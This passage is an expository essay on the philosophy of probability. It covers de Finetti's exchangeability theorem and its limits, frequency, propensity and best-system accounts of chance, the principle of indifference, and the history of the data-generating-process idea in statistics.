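This is close to what an objectivist would say, but de Finetti refused to treat a long-run frequency as the sign of an unknown probability behind it (Elliot 2019, *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*). Frequencies mattered to him because people can observe them and use them to form opinions. Nobody can observe the limit of an infinite series, though, which is awkward given his own standard for meaningful statements.

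A forecasting rule can replace the prior. Suppose Anna has never thought about priors, but says that after k point-up landings in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands point up is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After seven in ten, she says 8/12. Draws from Pólya's urn follow the same rule, because after n draws, k of them red, the urn holds n + 2 balls, of which k + 1 are red.

Multiplying her forecasts gives her probability for a whole record. The denominators are 2, 3 and so on up to n + 1. The numerators run from 1 to k for the tosses that landed point up and from 1 to n − k for the others. The order in which they appear makes no difference to the product, so her beliefs are exchangeable, and the probability of any record with k ups is

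k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

For seven ups and three downs this is 1/1,320, the same as the area under the likelihood. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) records with k ups, so every number of ups from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). As n grows, the equally probable proportions 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 fill the interval evenly, so Q is the uniform distribution. Dawid notes that Bayes himself derived his uniform prior for the unobservable parameter from the judgement that every number of successes is equally probable.

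*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) proves that an exchangeable believer's forecasts along a single sequence determine all of that person's beliefs about it, and therefore the prior. Suppose the tack keeps landing point up and Anna's successive forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The running products of these forecasts, starting with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and higher powers under her prior. Only the uniform distribution has this whole series of averages.

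This also helps with the problem of whether to spread belief evenly over θ or over θ². Spreading it evenly over θ gives probability 1/2 to point up on the first toss, while spreading it evenly over θ² gives 2/3. So the two priors are different opinions about an observable toss. The theorem doesn't determine which opinion to hold, and subjectivists don't expect it to.

The forecasting rule does not depend on an infinite series either. Zabell (1989) describes a finite version due to the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which the fraction of successes in a fixed number of trials replaces the unknown chance. Suppose there will be only three tosses, and Anna thinks 0, 1, 2 and 3 ups equally probable. Her probability is 1/2 that the first toss lands point up and 1/3 that the first two do, so after one success she gives the next a probability of 2/3, as before. The answer would be the same with three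 million tosses.

### Two balls and a limited supply of tosses

The theorem fails for some finite sets of outcomes. If an urn holds one red ball and one black ball and both are drawn at random, each order has probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But they are not a mixture of i.i.d. draws. In such a mixture, the probability of two reds would be the average of θ², where θ is the chance of red. Two reds are impossible, so θ would have to be 0 with certainty. Two blacks are also impossible, so θ would also have to be 1 with certainty, which is a contradiction. According to *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023), de Finetti had already discussed cases like this.

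The general reason is that, in i.i.d. draws with an unknown θ, seeing an outcome never makes the same outcome less probable on the next draw. Kerns (2006) shows that in any such mixture of 0/1 outcomes, the covariance between two outcomes equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. Drawing a red ball and keeping it makes another red ball less probable, so the covariance between those draws is negative. Bernardo and Smith give an example with three quantities, exactly two of which equal 1, where each of the three arrangements has probability 1/3. Adding a fourth quantity cannot keep the beliefs exchangeable, because any three of the four would have to include exactly two 1s, which is impossible.

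The failure is slight when the full sequence is much longer than the part we are interested in. The first two cards from a shuffled pack of 52 are both red with probability 0.245, compared with 0.25 for independent draws. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) bound the error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. If someone has exchangeable beliefs about n observations, each of which can take c values, then some mixture of i.i.d. distributions gives every event involving the first k observations a probability within 2ck/n of theirs. For ten tosses of a tack out of a possible 1,000, the bound is 2 × 2 × 10/1,000, or 0.04. Out of 100,000 it is 0.0004. If an observation can take infinitely many values, the bound is k(k − 1)/n, which is 0.09 for ten measurements out of 1,000. Their examples show that these rates cannot be improved.

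With both balls drawn from the urn of two, the limit on the difference is 4, which is uninformative because probabilities never differ by more than 1. Even then, an exact statement is possible. Kerns reports a result of Kendall's that any finite set of exchangeable events is equivalent to drawing without replacement from an urn whose make-up is uncertain. If Anna thinks the tack will break after 1,000 tosses, she can take the parameter to be the proportion of those 1,000 that land point up. She could in principle count these, so by de Finetti's own standard the proportion is a better parameter than the limit of an endless series, but the neat formula then holds only approximately.

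### Weaker and stronger symmetries

People often have reasons to treat some observations differently from others. Bernardo and Smith imagine someone tossing an all-metal tack on the odd-numbered tosses and a plastic-coated one on the even-numbered tosses. Anna might regard the tosses of each tack as exchangeable without being willing to swap results between tacks. De Finetti called such beliefs partially exchangeable. If the series for each tack could go on forever, Anna's probability for a record with j ups in m tosses of the metal tack and k ups in n tosses of the other is

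∫∫ αʲ(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ βᵏ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dQ(α, β),

where α and β are the two long-run proportions. Her prior Q covers both together, so evidence about one tack can count as evidence about the other. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) explains that de Finetti saw this as a kind of reasoning by analogy.

Suppose Anna thinks that each tack lands point up either 40% or 70% of the time in the long run. She gives probability 0.4 to both being 40% tacks, 0.4 to both being 70% tacks, and 0.1 to each of the two ways they could differ. Before any tosses, her probability for point up is 0.55 with either tack. If the metal tack then lands point up seven times in ten, her probability for it rises to 0.66. Her probability for the plastic-coated tack, which nobody has tossed, rises to 0.62.

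Someone who thinks that each toss depends on how the tack last landed, as it may have done in Beckett and Diaconis's experiment, could ignore order in a more limited way. They could give two records the same probability if both start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of step (up to up, up to down, down to up and down to down). For example, 11010 and 10110 would get the same probability, because both start with up and have one step from up to up, two from up to down and one from down to up. Diaconis and Freedman proved that if the person is also certain that the first result will keep recurring, these beliefs are a mixture of Markov chains, in which the probability of each result depends only on the one before it. The unknown parameters are then the probability of up after an up and the probability of up after a down.

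A stronger symmetry produces the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for measurement errors. Suppose Anna thinks that only the sum of the squared errors matters. She then finds errors of 3 and 4 as plausible as errors of 5 and 0, because both pairs of squares sum to 25. If she learned the sum of N squared errors, she would spread her belief evenly over the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. As N grows, any few coordinates of a random point on that sphere behave more and more like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. An unlimited series of errors therefore looks to Anna like i.i.d. draws from a normal distribution with an unknown variance, which is the long-run average of the squared errors. The sphere plays the same role here as the urn in the thumbtack example. In 1981 Adrian Smith, Bernardo's co-author, proved a similar result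 for measurements whose mean is also unknown.

Poirier (2010) argues in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that representation theorems help people understand parameters, priors and likelihoods in subjectivist terms. This is most convincing for the thumbtack, where almost anyone can say whether the order of tosses seems relevant. But hardly anyone has an opinion about rotating a list of 50 measurement errors in 50 dimensions. A scientist is more likely to choose the normal model out of habit or because it fits, and learn about the symmetry afterwards. Bernardo and Smith admit that looking for symmetries won't help much in some problems, and that people then have to choose a model more pragmatically.

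### Models that people with different priors share

Bob, who has the Beta(50,50) prior, and Anna, who has the uniform prior, forecast the next toss differently even after seeing the same ten results. But both regard the tosses as exchangeable, so both use the likelihood θ⁷(1 − θ)³ and differ only in how they weight the values of θ. They agree, for example, on how much more probable the ten results are if the long-run proportion is 0.7 than if it is 0.5.

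Lauritzen (1984) describes this geometrically in *Extreme Point Models in Statistics*. Any average of two exchangeable opinions is also an exchangeable opinion, just as any point between two points of a triangle is also in the triangle. The i.i.d. distributions are like the corners, which are not averages of any other points. Every exchangeable opinion is a weighted average of the i.i.d. distributions, and the weights are the prior. A statistical model is then the set of corners for a particular symmetry, and anyone who accepts the symmetry accepts the model, whatever their prior.

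Dawid calls such models intersubjective. They let a subjectivist explain why a scientific paper can report a likelihood without reporting anyone's prior. All readers who make the same symmetry judgment share the likelihood, and none of them has to suppose that one of the distributions in the model produced the data. Carla, who thinks the tack is bending, doesn't make that judgment, so she has a different model.

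*Redesigning quantum theory* goes further and treats the theorem as an account of how gamblers with different beliefs ought to come to agree through repeated experiments. Anna and Bob nearly agree after 1,000 tosses, but this depends on their priors. If Bob had been certain from the start that the long-run proportion was below one half, he would never give "point up" a probability above one half, however many tosses he watched.

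### Does the theorem get rid of chances?

De Finetti took the theorem to show that unknown probabilities are unnecessary. An objectivist who believes the tosses are i.i.d. with an unknown chance makes the same forecasts and accepts the same bets as a subjectivist whose exchangeable beliefs have the same Q. The objectivist also claims that the tack really has this unknown chance, but the claim changes neither the forecasts nor the bets. De Finetti could also explain why people are drawn to this claim, since exchangeable beliefs have the same mathematical form as beliefs about an unknown chance.

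The British statistician I. J. Good held that the theorem shows only that a person with exchangeable beliefs behaves *as if* there were physical probabilities. Someone can accept this and still think that physical probabilities exist. If two people always act the same way, one because she believes in physical probabilities and the other because he ignores the order of the tosses, we cannot tell from their actions which of them is right about the tack.

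A limiting frequency would be a good candidate for a physical probability, but Dawid warns that the theorem does not guarantee that one exists in the physical world. It only commits Anna to believing with probability 1 that the limit exists, and that belief "could be quite out of touch with reality".

I think Good is right about what the mathematics proves. De Finetti's stronger conclusion needs a further premise, that we should not believe in anything that makes no difference to our forecasts. An objectivist will reject this premise and add that chances do make a difference, because they explain why Anna should ignore the order of the tosses. On this view, she ignores it because she thinks the tack has the same chance of landing point up each time. De Finetti would reply that she ignores the order because nothing she knows makes one toss different from another.

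The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that this ignorance is enough. Someone who knows little about a sequence should be unsure whether it comes from a stable chance process, a deterministic mechanism or a process in which each result depends on the one before, and that uncertainty makes their beliefs non-exchangeable. Suppose Dev gives probability 0.99 to the tosses being exchangeable with a uniform prior, and 0.01 to a mechanism that strictly alternates, starting with heads. After HTHTHTHTHT, he gives the mechanism a probability of about 0.97 and heads on the next toss about 0.98. After HHTTHTTHHT, which also has five heads, he gives heads 0.5, so even his small initial suspicion of a mechanism makes the order of the results matter a great deal to his prediction.

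De Finetti could apply his theorem to the larger part of Dev's beliefs, where the unknown chance would again become a long-run proportion, and treat the alternating pattern as an ordinary prediction about the tosses. This works, but exchangeability is then a more demanding judgement than it looks, because Anna has to be certain that there is no such pattern.

### The game of red or blue

Gillies, whose *The subjective theory* sets out de Finetti's position sympathetically, thinks the attempt to replace chances with exchangeability fails. His example is a game from the philosopher Karl Popper. In one version, someone behind a screen tosses a fair coin repeatedly and keeps a running total that starts at 0, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. After each toss the person announces "blue" if the total is 0 or more and "red" if it is below 0. The tosses HHTTTT take the total to 1, 2,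 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the announcements are four blues followed by two reds.

Anna hears only the colours. She has no reason to think their order matters, so she judges them exchangeable and uses the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2). If she hears 900 blues and then 100 reds, she gives blue a probability of 901/1,002, or about 0.90, on the next toss. But blue is impossible, because the total is now an even number below zero, so it is −2 or lower and one toss cannot bring it back to 0. After one more red, the probability of blue is only 1/102. An opponent who knew the rules could sell Anna bets on blue at £0.90 each and would almost never have to pay out. If the next 1,000 announcements were also red, she would still give blue a probability of 0.45.

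More data would not correct Anna's mistake. In a long game, there is a probability of about 0.41 that one of the colours comes up at least 90% of the time, because a running total that has moved far from 0 takes a long time to return. With probability 1, the proportion of blues never settles to a limit, but Anna's exchangeable beliefs give probability 1 to its settling.

Gillies argues that exchangeability is a safe assumption only when the events really are independent, which is true of the coin tosses but not of the colour announcements. If so, de Finetti's method relies on the objective facts he wanted to do without. According to *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), a blog's summary of the argument, Gillies concludes that there do seem to be real objective probabilities.

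De Finetti could reasonably reply that nobody has to judge the colours exchangeable. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, he did not regard exchangeability as a requirement of rationality, and Bernardo and Smith also say that it has no special status. Anyone who heard 900 blues followed by 100 reds would notice the runs. Suppose Bob had decided beforehand that each colour might depend on the one before, and used the same forecasting rule separately for announcements that follow a blue and those that follow a red. All 99 announcements that followed a red were red, so he would give red a probability of 100/101, or 0.99, for the next announcement. His beliefs are as subjective as Anna's, but they lead to much better forecasts.

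A subjectivist can even describe the game without mentioning chances. Someone who knows the rules, regards the *coin tosses* as exchangeable and is practically certain that about half will be heads must, to be coherent, expect long runs of one colour. The facts this person knows about the screen, the coin and the running total are ordinary ones that anyone could check. Gillies needs the further claim that the tosses are physically independent, which the game does not establish.

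The example is more damaging to the idea that exchangeability is a modest assumption to make in ignorance. Dawid describes it as one that people would often regard as "extremely weak and reasonable", at least as an approximation. For Anna it was very strong, because it ruled out every pattern that could have helped her. If she updates by Bayes' theorem alone, the runs will never lead her to give it up. How she might reasonably give it up anyway is a question about checking models. Her probabilities were coherent throughout, so de Finetti could not call them wrong, just as he could not call the numerologist's wrong.

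## The case for objective probability

An objectivist can explain that Anna's forecasts in Gillies's game, though coherent, were bad because she gave "blue" a probability of 0.90 when its chance was 0. The objectivist then has to explain what a chance is.

### Frequencies

On the simplest view, a chance is a proportion. The English logician John Venn, writing in 1876 about the numbers of boys and girls born, concluded that probability "is nothing but that proportion". The thumbtack's probability of landing point up is then the fraction of its actual tosses that land point up. Anyone can count those tosses, so this view meets de Finetti's demand for something people can check.

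The philosopher Alan Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on interpretations of probability, objects that actual frequencies are too coarse to be probabilities. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its frequency of heads is 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. A coin that nobody tosses would have no probability of heads, although it would still have a diameter if nobody measured it. Any coin tossed an odd number of times would count as biased. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the probability of exactly half a million heads is only about 0.0008, so nearly every fair coin tossed that often would also count as slightly biased.

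The account also produces probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek puts himself in a class with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than 7 feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that his probability of being less than 7 feet tall is one half.

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, held that the only aim of probability theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. He used infinite sequences, which he called collectives, because finite ones would be too coarse. In a collective, the proportion of each outcome approaches a limit, which is that outcome's probability. The limit must also stay the same in any infinite subsequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier outcomes to decide whether to include the next one.

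In the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on, the proportion of heads approaches one half, but the sequence is not a collective, because a gambler who bets on heads only at the odd-numbered tosses always wins. The encyclopedia article *Von Mises, Richard* describes the condition that excludes such sequences as the mathematical equivalent of the impossibility of a gambling system. The rules for selecting tosses must be restricted, because gamblers who could select tosses by their results could pick out all the heads, and no sequence containing both heads and tails would qualify. Abraham Wald showed in 1938 that collectives exist under precise conditions, and in 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the rules that a mechanical procedure could carry out.

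Von Mises accepted that single events have no probability on his theory. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Yap (2022) still recommends his maxim, "first the collective, then the probability". Hájek replies to von Mises that "probability of death" should have no meaning for a million people either, because they are not an infinite sequence.

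No real sequence of tosses is infinite, so the limit is hypothetical: the proportion that *would* emerge if someone tossed the coin forever and it never wore out. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about what would happen then. The limit also depends on the order of the results. In their usual order, half of the whole numbers are even, but if we list them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, the proportion of even numbers settles at one quarter. Similarly, coin tosses made on a train that moved back and forth could be ordered from west to east instead of by time, though the order in time may seem more natural. Finally, no finite record restricts the limit. A tack that has landed point up 700,000 times in a million could still have a limit of 0.1.

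Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who also identified probability with limiting frequency, answered the last problem by proposing that we always estimate the limit by the proportion observed so far. If there is a limit, the estimates will eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and stay there. If there is no limit, no other method would have found one. But many other rules share this advantage, including Anna's (k + 1)/(n + 2), and no such rule guarantees that the estimate will be close after any particular number of tosses.

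Frequentists can also say that an infinite sequence is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface. In *Frequentism-as-model*, Hennig (2020) thinks that traditional frequentists say this to answer critics and then ignore it when they analyse data. He recommends thinking about a situation temporarily *as if* a frequentist process had generated it, without implying that one did. This avoids most of Hájek's objections, because nobody has to show what an endless series of tosses would produce. But it gives up the claim that 0.7 is a fact about the tack, so it defends frequentist methods and not objective probability.

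### Tendencies

The philosopher Karl Popper came to reject the frequency account because of single events. In an example from 1959, someone throws a loaded die thousands of times, and a quarter of the throws are sixes. Two or three throws in the sequence use a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the sequence is 1/4, but the probability of a six on each fair throw seems to be 1/6. A frequentist can reply that a proper sequence includes only throws made under the same conditions. Popper thought this conceded his point, because the conditions then determine the probability, and they exist even if the die is thrown only once.

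Popper concluded that a probability is a propensity, meaning a tendency of an experimental set-up to produce certain results. He particularly wanted to make sense of quantum mechanics, in which a single radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. The American philosopher Charles Peirce had proposed something similar in 1910, comparing a die's tendency to a man's habit, but he thought the tendency belonged to the die alone. Popper's version suits the thumbtack better, since a tack may tend to land differently on a rug than on tiles.

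In Popper's early version of the propensity theory, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land six about one sixth of the time in the long run. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability*, objects that a fair die need not do this, because a series of only sixes is possible. A frequency near 1/6 is only highly probable, so the definition is circular in the same way that de Finetti found frequency definitions to be. Gillies, who defends a long-run theory, answers that scientists can treat a claim about a propensity as refuted when it makes the data extremely improbable.

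The philosopher Ronald Giere defines propensities without referring to frequencies. He holds that the die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land six on each throw, and he compares propensities to electric charge. Christopher Hitchcock, another philosopher, finds the comparison misleading. Physicists discovered by experiment that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel, but it's hard to imagine an experiment that would show whether the propensities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. Critics therefore suspect that "propensity" is only a name for whatever makes the die land as it does.

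Paul Humphreys raised a more precise difficulty, which he restates in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*. Suppose a source emits 100 photons, and 50 reach a half-silvered mirror, which reflects 25 and lets the other 25 through. Every photon that passes through the mirror reached it, so the probability that a photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But later events don't influence earlier ones, so Humphreys argues that a photon's propensity to reach the mirror is one half whether or not it later passes through. If conditional probabilities are propensities, the same quantity is both 1 and one half.

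Schwarz replies in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* that each set-up has its own probability function, which covers everything that can happen in it. The conditional probability is the ratio of two of its values, 0.25/0.25, and need not be interpreted as the power of a later event to bring about an earlier one. In *The Chances of Propensities*, Suárez also uses the propensity to label a whole probability function instead of treating it as a conditional probability. This removes the contradiction, but then some of the probabilities in a set-up don't measure the strength of any tendency.

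Others have made larger changes. James Fetzer and Donald Nute devised a separate calculus for causal tendencies. *Propensities and pragmatism* recommends returning to Peirce and giving up the claim that propensities *are* probabilities. On such a view, the tack's propensity shows in its chances, as a person's habits show in what they do. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* argues that Gillies's theory, which keeps the claim, is open to a version of Humphreys's problem. Hájek (2023) records in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that Gillies denies that the problem forces anyone to abandon the standard rules. David Miller, an editor of Popper's writings, argued in *Single-case probabilities* (1991) that propensities still provide the only objective account that makes proper sense of single events as well as long runs.

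### The Principal Principle

Even if propensities are consistent, it is not obvious why anyone should let them guide their beliefs. In 1980 the American philosopher David Lewis stated the connection as a rule, the Principal Principle:

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x.

Here C is a rational person's degrees of belief at the start of enquiry, and ch(A) is the chance of the event A. Someone who knows only that the tack has a 0.7 chance of landing point up should believe to degree 0.7 that it will. The rule concerns the start of enquiry because some evidence makes the chance irrelevant. After seeing that the covered coin landed heads, Spiegelhalter shouldn't give heads a probability of one half just because that was its chance before he flipped it.

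The principle also explains how data can be evidence about chances. Suppose Anna thinks that the tosses are independent and that the tack's chance of landing point up is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The principle then implies that she must consider the ten results about 2.3 times as probable if the chance is 0.7 as if it is 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, her probability that the chance is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.69. After 700 point-up landings in 1,000 tosses, she would be practically certain that it is 0.7.

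Lewis agreed with subjectivists that people have degrees of belief, but he thought those beliefs make sense only if there are chances as well. People defer to some probabilities over their own opinions. A physicist who learns that a radium atom's chance of decaying within a year is 0.0004 adopts that number, whatever she guessed before. She also keeps it when she learns the atom's age or hears how many other atoms decayed last year. People don't defer to a friend's hunch in this way, since a little more information could outweigh it. Someone who believes in chances can say that there is a correct number, and that frequencies and experts deserve trust as guides to it.

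A subjectivist can answer that deference has the same form when no chance is involved. The philosopher Haim Gaifman writes the rule for trusting an expert as

P(A | pr(A) = x) = x,

where P stands for a person's own probabilities and pr for the expert's. If Anna trusts a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.1, she gives it 0.1 too. The forecaster's number is a degree of belief as well, and Anna may trust it simply because the forecaster has seen more data than she has. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposes that people should defer in the same way to their own future opinions.

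Deferring to a known frequency follows from exchangeability. Suppose Anna learns that exactly 700 of 1,000 tosses of a tack landed point up, but not which ones. Since her probabilities don't depend on the order of the tosses, she gives every toss the same probability of having landed point up. These 1,000 probabilities must add up to the known total of 700, so each is 0.7. She has adopted the frequency as her probability without assuming that the tack has an objective chance of landing point up.

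Objectivists can reply that only some frequencies should be trusted in this way, since the frequency of past blues misled Anna in Gillies's game. For games, a subjectivist can always point to some ordinary fact, such as the running total, that would have improved the forecast. A subjectivist will find it harder to do this for the radium atom if, as many physicists think, there is no further fact to learn.

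### Chances as the best summary

Lewis still had to say what chances are, and he didn't want them to be propensities. He wrote in 1994 that he could see, if only dimly, why it might be rational to match one's beliefs to frequencies and symmetries, but not why it would be rational to match them to some mysterious further quantity. He therefore defined chances in terms of the actual events in the history of the universe.

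Many theories could summarise those events. A good summary is simple but also strong, meaning that it conveys a lot. If it includes probabilities, it should also fit, meaning that it gives a high probability to what actually happened. According to Lewis, the laws of nature are the theorems of the summary that best balances these virtues, and objective chances are the probabilities in those laws.

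Suppose a small universe contains 1,000 coin tosses, of which 503 land heads. A complete list of the results is too complex to be a good summary, and "every coin lands heads or tails" is too weak. A better summary is that each toss independently has a 0.503 chance of landing heads, but a chance of 0.5 is simpler. The actual record is only about 2% more probable at 0.503 than at 0.5, which hardly justifies the extra digits. So the chance is probably 0.5, even though the frequency is 0.503.

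This solves several problems with frequencies. A coin tossed only once can have a chance of one half of landing heads, because the summary covers all coins. The chance that a rare kind of atom will decay can come from a law about atoms in general. The class containing Hájek and the Eiffel Tower provides no chances, because including it would make the summary more complicated and hardly more informative.

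Lewis's critics ask who decides what counts as simple, since anyone could call a complicated theory "T" and state it in one letter. Lewis answers that a theory must be stated in a language whose basic terms refer to natural properties, but empiricists doubt that nature sorts properties into natural and unnatural ones. He also worried that the right balance of virtues might depend on human psychology, and hoped that one summary would win by any reasonable standard. The philosopher Carl Hoefer accepts this dependence on people and looks for the summary that is best *for us*. That summary can include chances for trains running on time even if there are no laws about punctuality.

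A more serious problem, which Lewis called "the big bad bug", is undermining. Imagine a universe with only four coin tosses, two of which land heads. Suppose for simplicity that the best summary always sets the chance of heads equal to the actual proportion, which here is one half. The chance of four heads is then 1/16. But if all four tosses had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1. So anyone who knows that the chance is one half also knows that there will not be four heads, and should give that outcome a probability of 0, whereas the Principal Principle requires 1/16.

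In 1994 Lewis adopted a repair that the philosophers Ned Hall and Michael Thau had worked out. In simplified form, the revised principle is

C(A | T) = ch_T(A | T),

where T is the statement that a particular theory is the best summary and ch_T gives the chances under that theory. In the example, T is true for the six sequences with exactly two heads. None of them has four heads, so both sides of the equation are 0.

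If the first toss lands heads, only one of the other three can be heads, so the revised principle has the strange consequence of giving heads on the second toss a probability of 1/3, although its chance is one half. The calculation is the same as for drawing balls from an urn without replacement. In a universe with a million tosses, half of them heads, the corresponding probability would be 499,999/999,999, so Lewis could keep the original principle as an extremely good approximation.

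Propensity theorists don't face this problem, because for them a tendency of one half is compatible with four heads in a row. They can take undermining as a sign that Lewis has described something other than chance. Hájek similarly objects that nine heads in ten tosses are compatible with any chance between 0 and 1, and that Lewis may have confused the best way of *estimating* chances with what chances are.

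Subjectivists have less reason to object, because best-system chances depend only on events that happen and on standards for summarising them. If the tack will break after 1,000 tosses, its best-system chance of landing point up will be close to the proportion of those tosses that land that way. De Finetti did not object to proportions, and would deny only that anyone *ought* to adopt the number as their own probability. Defenders of the account can reply with Schwarz's 2014 proof of the Principal Principle, but such a proof needs premises about rational belief that go beyond coherence.

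### The same evidence, the same probability

Some objectivists think that probability depends on information rather than being a feature of the world, and that, at least in many cases, the same information leads to the same probability. They include the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, the physicist Edwin Jaynes and the philosopher Jon Williamson. Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that probabilities are not in things, and he called the opposite belief the "mind projection fallacy". But he thought that if two people have the same information and assign different probabilities, at least one of them has made a mistake. Criminal investigations give this view some support, since the evidence can seem to favour one suspect's guilt over another's regardless of what the police believe.

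Jaynes's main tool was the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...),

which is largest when the probabilities are all equal. Jaynes recommended choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known. In his best-known example, the only information about a die is that its throws have averaged 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected of a fair die. The maximum-entropy probabilities for one to six are then about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Jaynes thought that any other choice would assume something the person doesn't know. Williamson's version is similar. A person's beliefs should obey the rules of probability and match the known evidence, and should otherwise be spread as evenly as possible over the basic outcomes.

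It is hard to say which outcomes are basic. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet, and we know nothing else about their size. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 foot?

| Spread belief evenly over | Possible range | Range for a side of at most 1 foot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1/4 |
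| Volume | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same event. This is the same problem as choosing between θ and θ² for the thumbtack, but here the answers differ by a factor of four, and there are no data to make them converge.

Jaynes replied that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same probabilities. If we know nothing about scale, our answer should not change when we switch from feet to metres, which leads to giving equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio. Suppose the side is between half a foot and 2 feet. It doubles from 1/2 to 1 and again from 1 to 2, so the probability that it is at most 1 foot is one half. The probability is the same if we use the area of a face, which quadruples in each step, or the volume, which goes up by a factor of eight.

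This is an improvement, but the answer depends on the minimum side length. The probability is 0.77 if the minimum is a tenth of a foot and 0.87 if it is a hundredth. The original problem sets no minimum, so the rule gives no probability, because the interval from 0 to 2 contains infinitely many doublings. The 2-foot limit is also information about scale, so it isn't clear that the rule should apply to this factory.

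Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors whether a statistician works with θ or θ². For ten tosses of the tack, the rule gives the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. If seven land point up, the probability that the next toss lands point up is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. But the prior depends on the plan for the experiment. Suppose the person had intended to keep tossing until the tack landed point down for the third time, and this happened on the tenth toss. The probability would then be 7.5/10.5, or about 0.71. The results are the same, and it's hard to see why the plan should change anyone's opinion of the tack.

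The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to derive probabilities from logic. His later work leads to a formula with an adjustable number λ (lambda). For the thumbtack, the probability that the next toss lands point up, after k ups in n tosses, is

(k + λ/2)/(n + λ).

Anna's uniform prior corresponds to λ = 2 and Bob's prior to λ = 100. The larger λ is, the more slowly a person learns from experience. Carnap began by looking for a single correct rule and ended by allowing a range of them, so he came close to conceding that logic can't settle the disagreement between Anna and Bob.

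The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that evidence determines probabilities even though logic alone does not. He refuses to define them by a procedure for measuring them, because he considers the demand for such definitions harmful in both science and philosophy. De Finetti's standard for a meaningful statement, by contrast, requires such a procedure. Because of Williamson's refusal, his theory can survive the failure of any particular rule for assigning probabilities, but Anna and Bob have no method for finding out which of them is right.

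Physics gives another reason for caution about indifference. If two photons can each be in one of two equivalent states, the probability that both are in the first state is 1/3, because swapping the photons doesn't produce a new arrangement, which leaves three equally probable ones. Counting the swapped arrangements separately would give four cases and a probability of 1/4. Physicists had to learn from experiments which cases to treat as equally probable.

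Philosophers have nevertheless continued to develop the principle of indifference. Roger White and Richard Pettigrew have defended versions of it since 2010. Susanna Rinard argued in 2014 that it leads to incoherence even if people use ranges of probabilities instead of exact numbers. In 2019 Benjamin Eva reformulated it as a rule for comparing how confident a person is in two statements. Best-system accounts of chance have also become more popular. Hájek expects philosophers to keep separate notions of physical, evidential and subjective probability, and Psillos and Stergiou, in *Probability and Induction* (2024), likewise treat "probability" as a word for several concepts.

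Hájek thinks the cube factory shows that the principle of indifference has limits, not that it is useless. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing distinguishes them, 1/3 for each door seems plainly right, and redescribing the problem doesn't seem to undermine that answer. De Finetti would also have said 1/3, but he would have denied that someone who assigned 1/2 to the left-hand door and 1/4 to each of the others had made a mistake.

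## The case for a true data generating process

Most statisticians assume that their data have a true data generating process without first deciding what a chance is. This habit is fairly recent.

### From populations to processes

Early statisticians mostly summarised data with averages, histograms and fitted curves. In Vovk and Shafer's *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid guesses that Karl Pearson used his frequency curves only to describe data. Shafer adds that these statisticians had real populations to describe, so the only generating process was the drawing of the sample.

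In 1922, the British statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that statisticians imagine a hypothetical infinite population and treat the actual data as a random sample from it. The ten thumbtack results, for example, are a sample from the endless tosses that someone could make under the same conditions. Spanos (2021) calls Fisher's proposal a paradigm shift. He sorts the assumptions of a statistical model into three groups, which concern the shape of the distribution, dependence between observations, and changes in the distribution from one observation to the next.

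Fisher did not always believe that his hypothetical population described how the data arose. Dawid separates Fisher's "production model", which describes how the data arose, from the "inferential model" Fisher used to analyse them. In one of Dawid's examples, researchers had used a rule to decide when to stop collecting data, and Fisher recommended analysing their table of counts as if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

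Economists resisted probability for longer, because figures for successive years are neither independent nor identically distributed. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo suggested treating all the figures in a data set as one observation from a joint distribution. Ten coin tosses are then a single draw from 1,024 possible sequences, and the tosses can depend on one another in any way. According to *Économétrie et Machine Learning* (2017), Haavelmo argued that averages, standard errors and correlations support inferences only if a probability model can express the process that generated the data. But Sucarrat, in *Econometric Reduction Theory and Philosophy* (2009), quotes him as saying that the joint distribution's existence "may be purely hypothetical".

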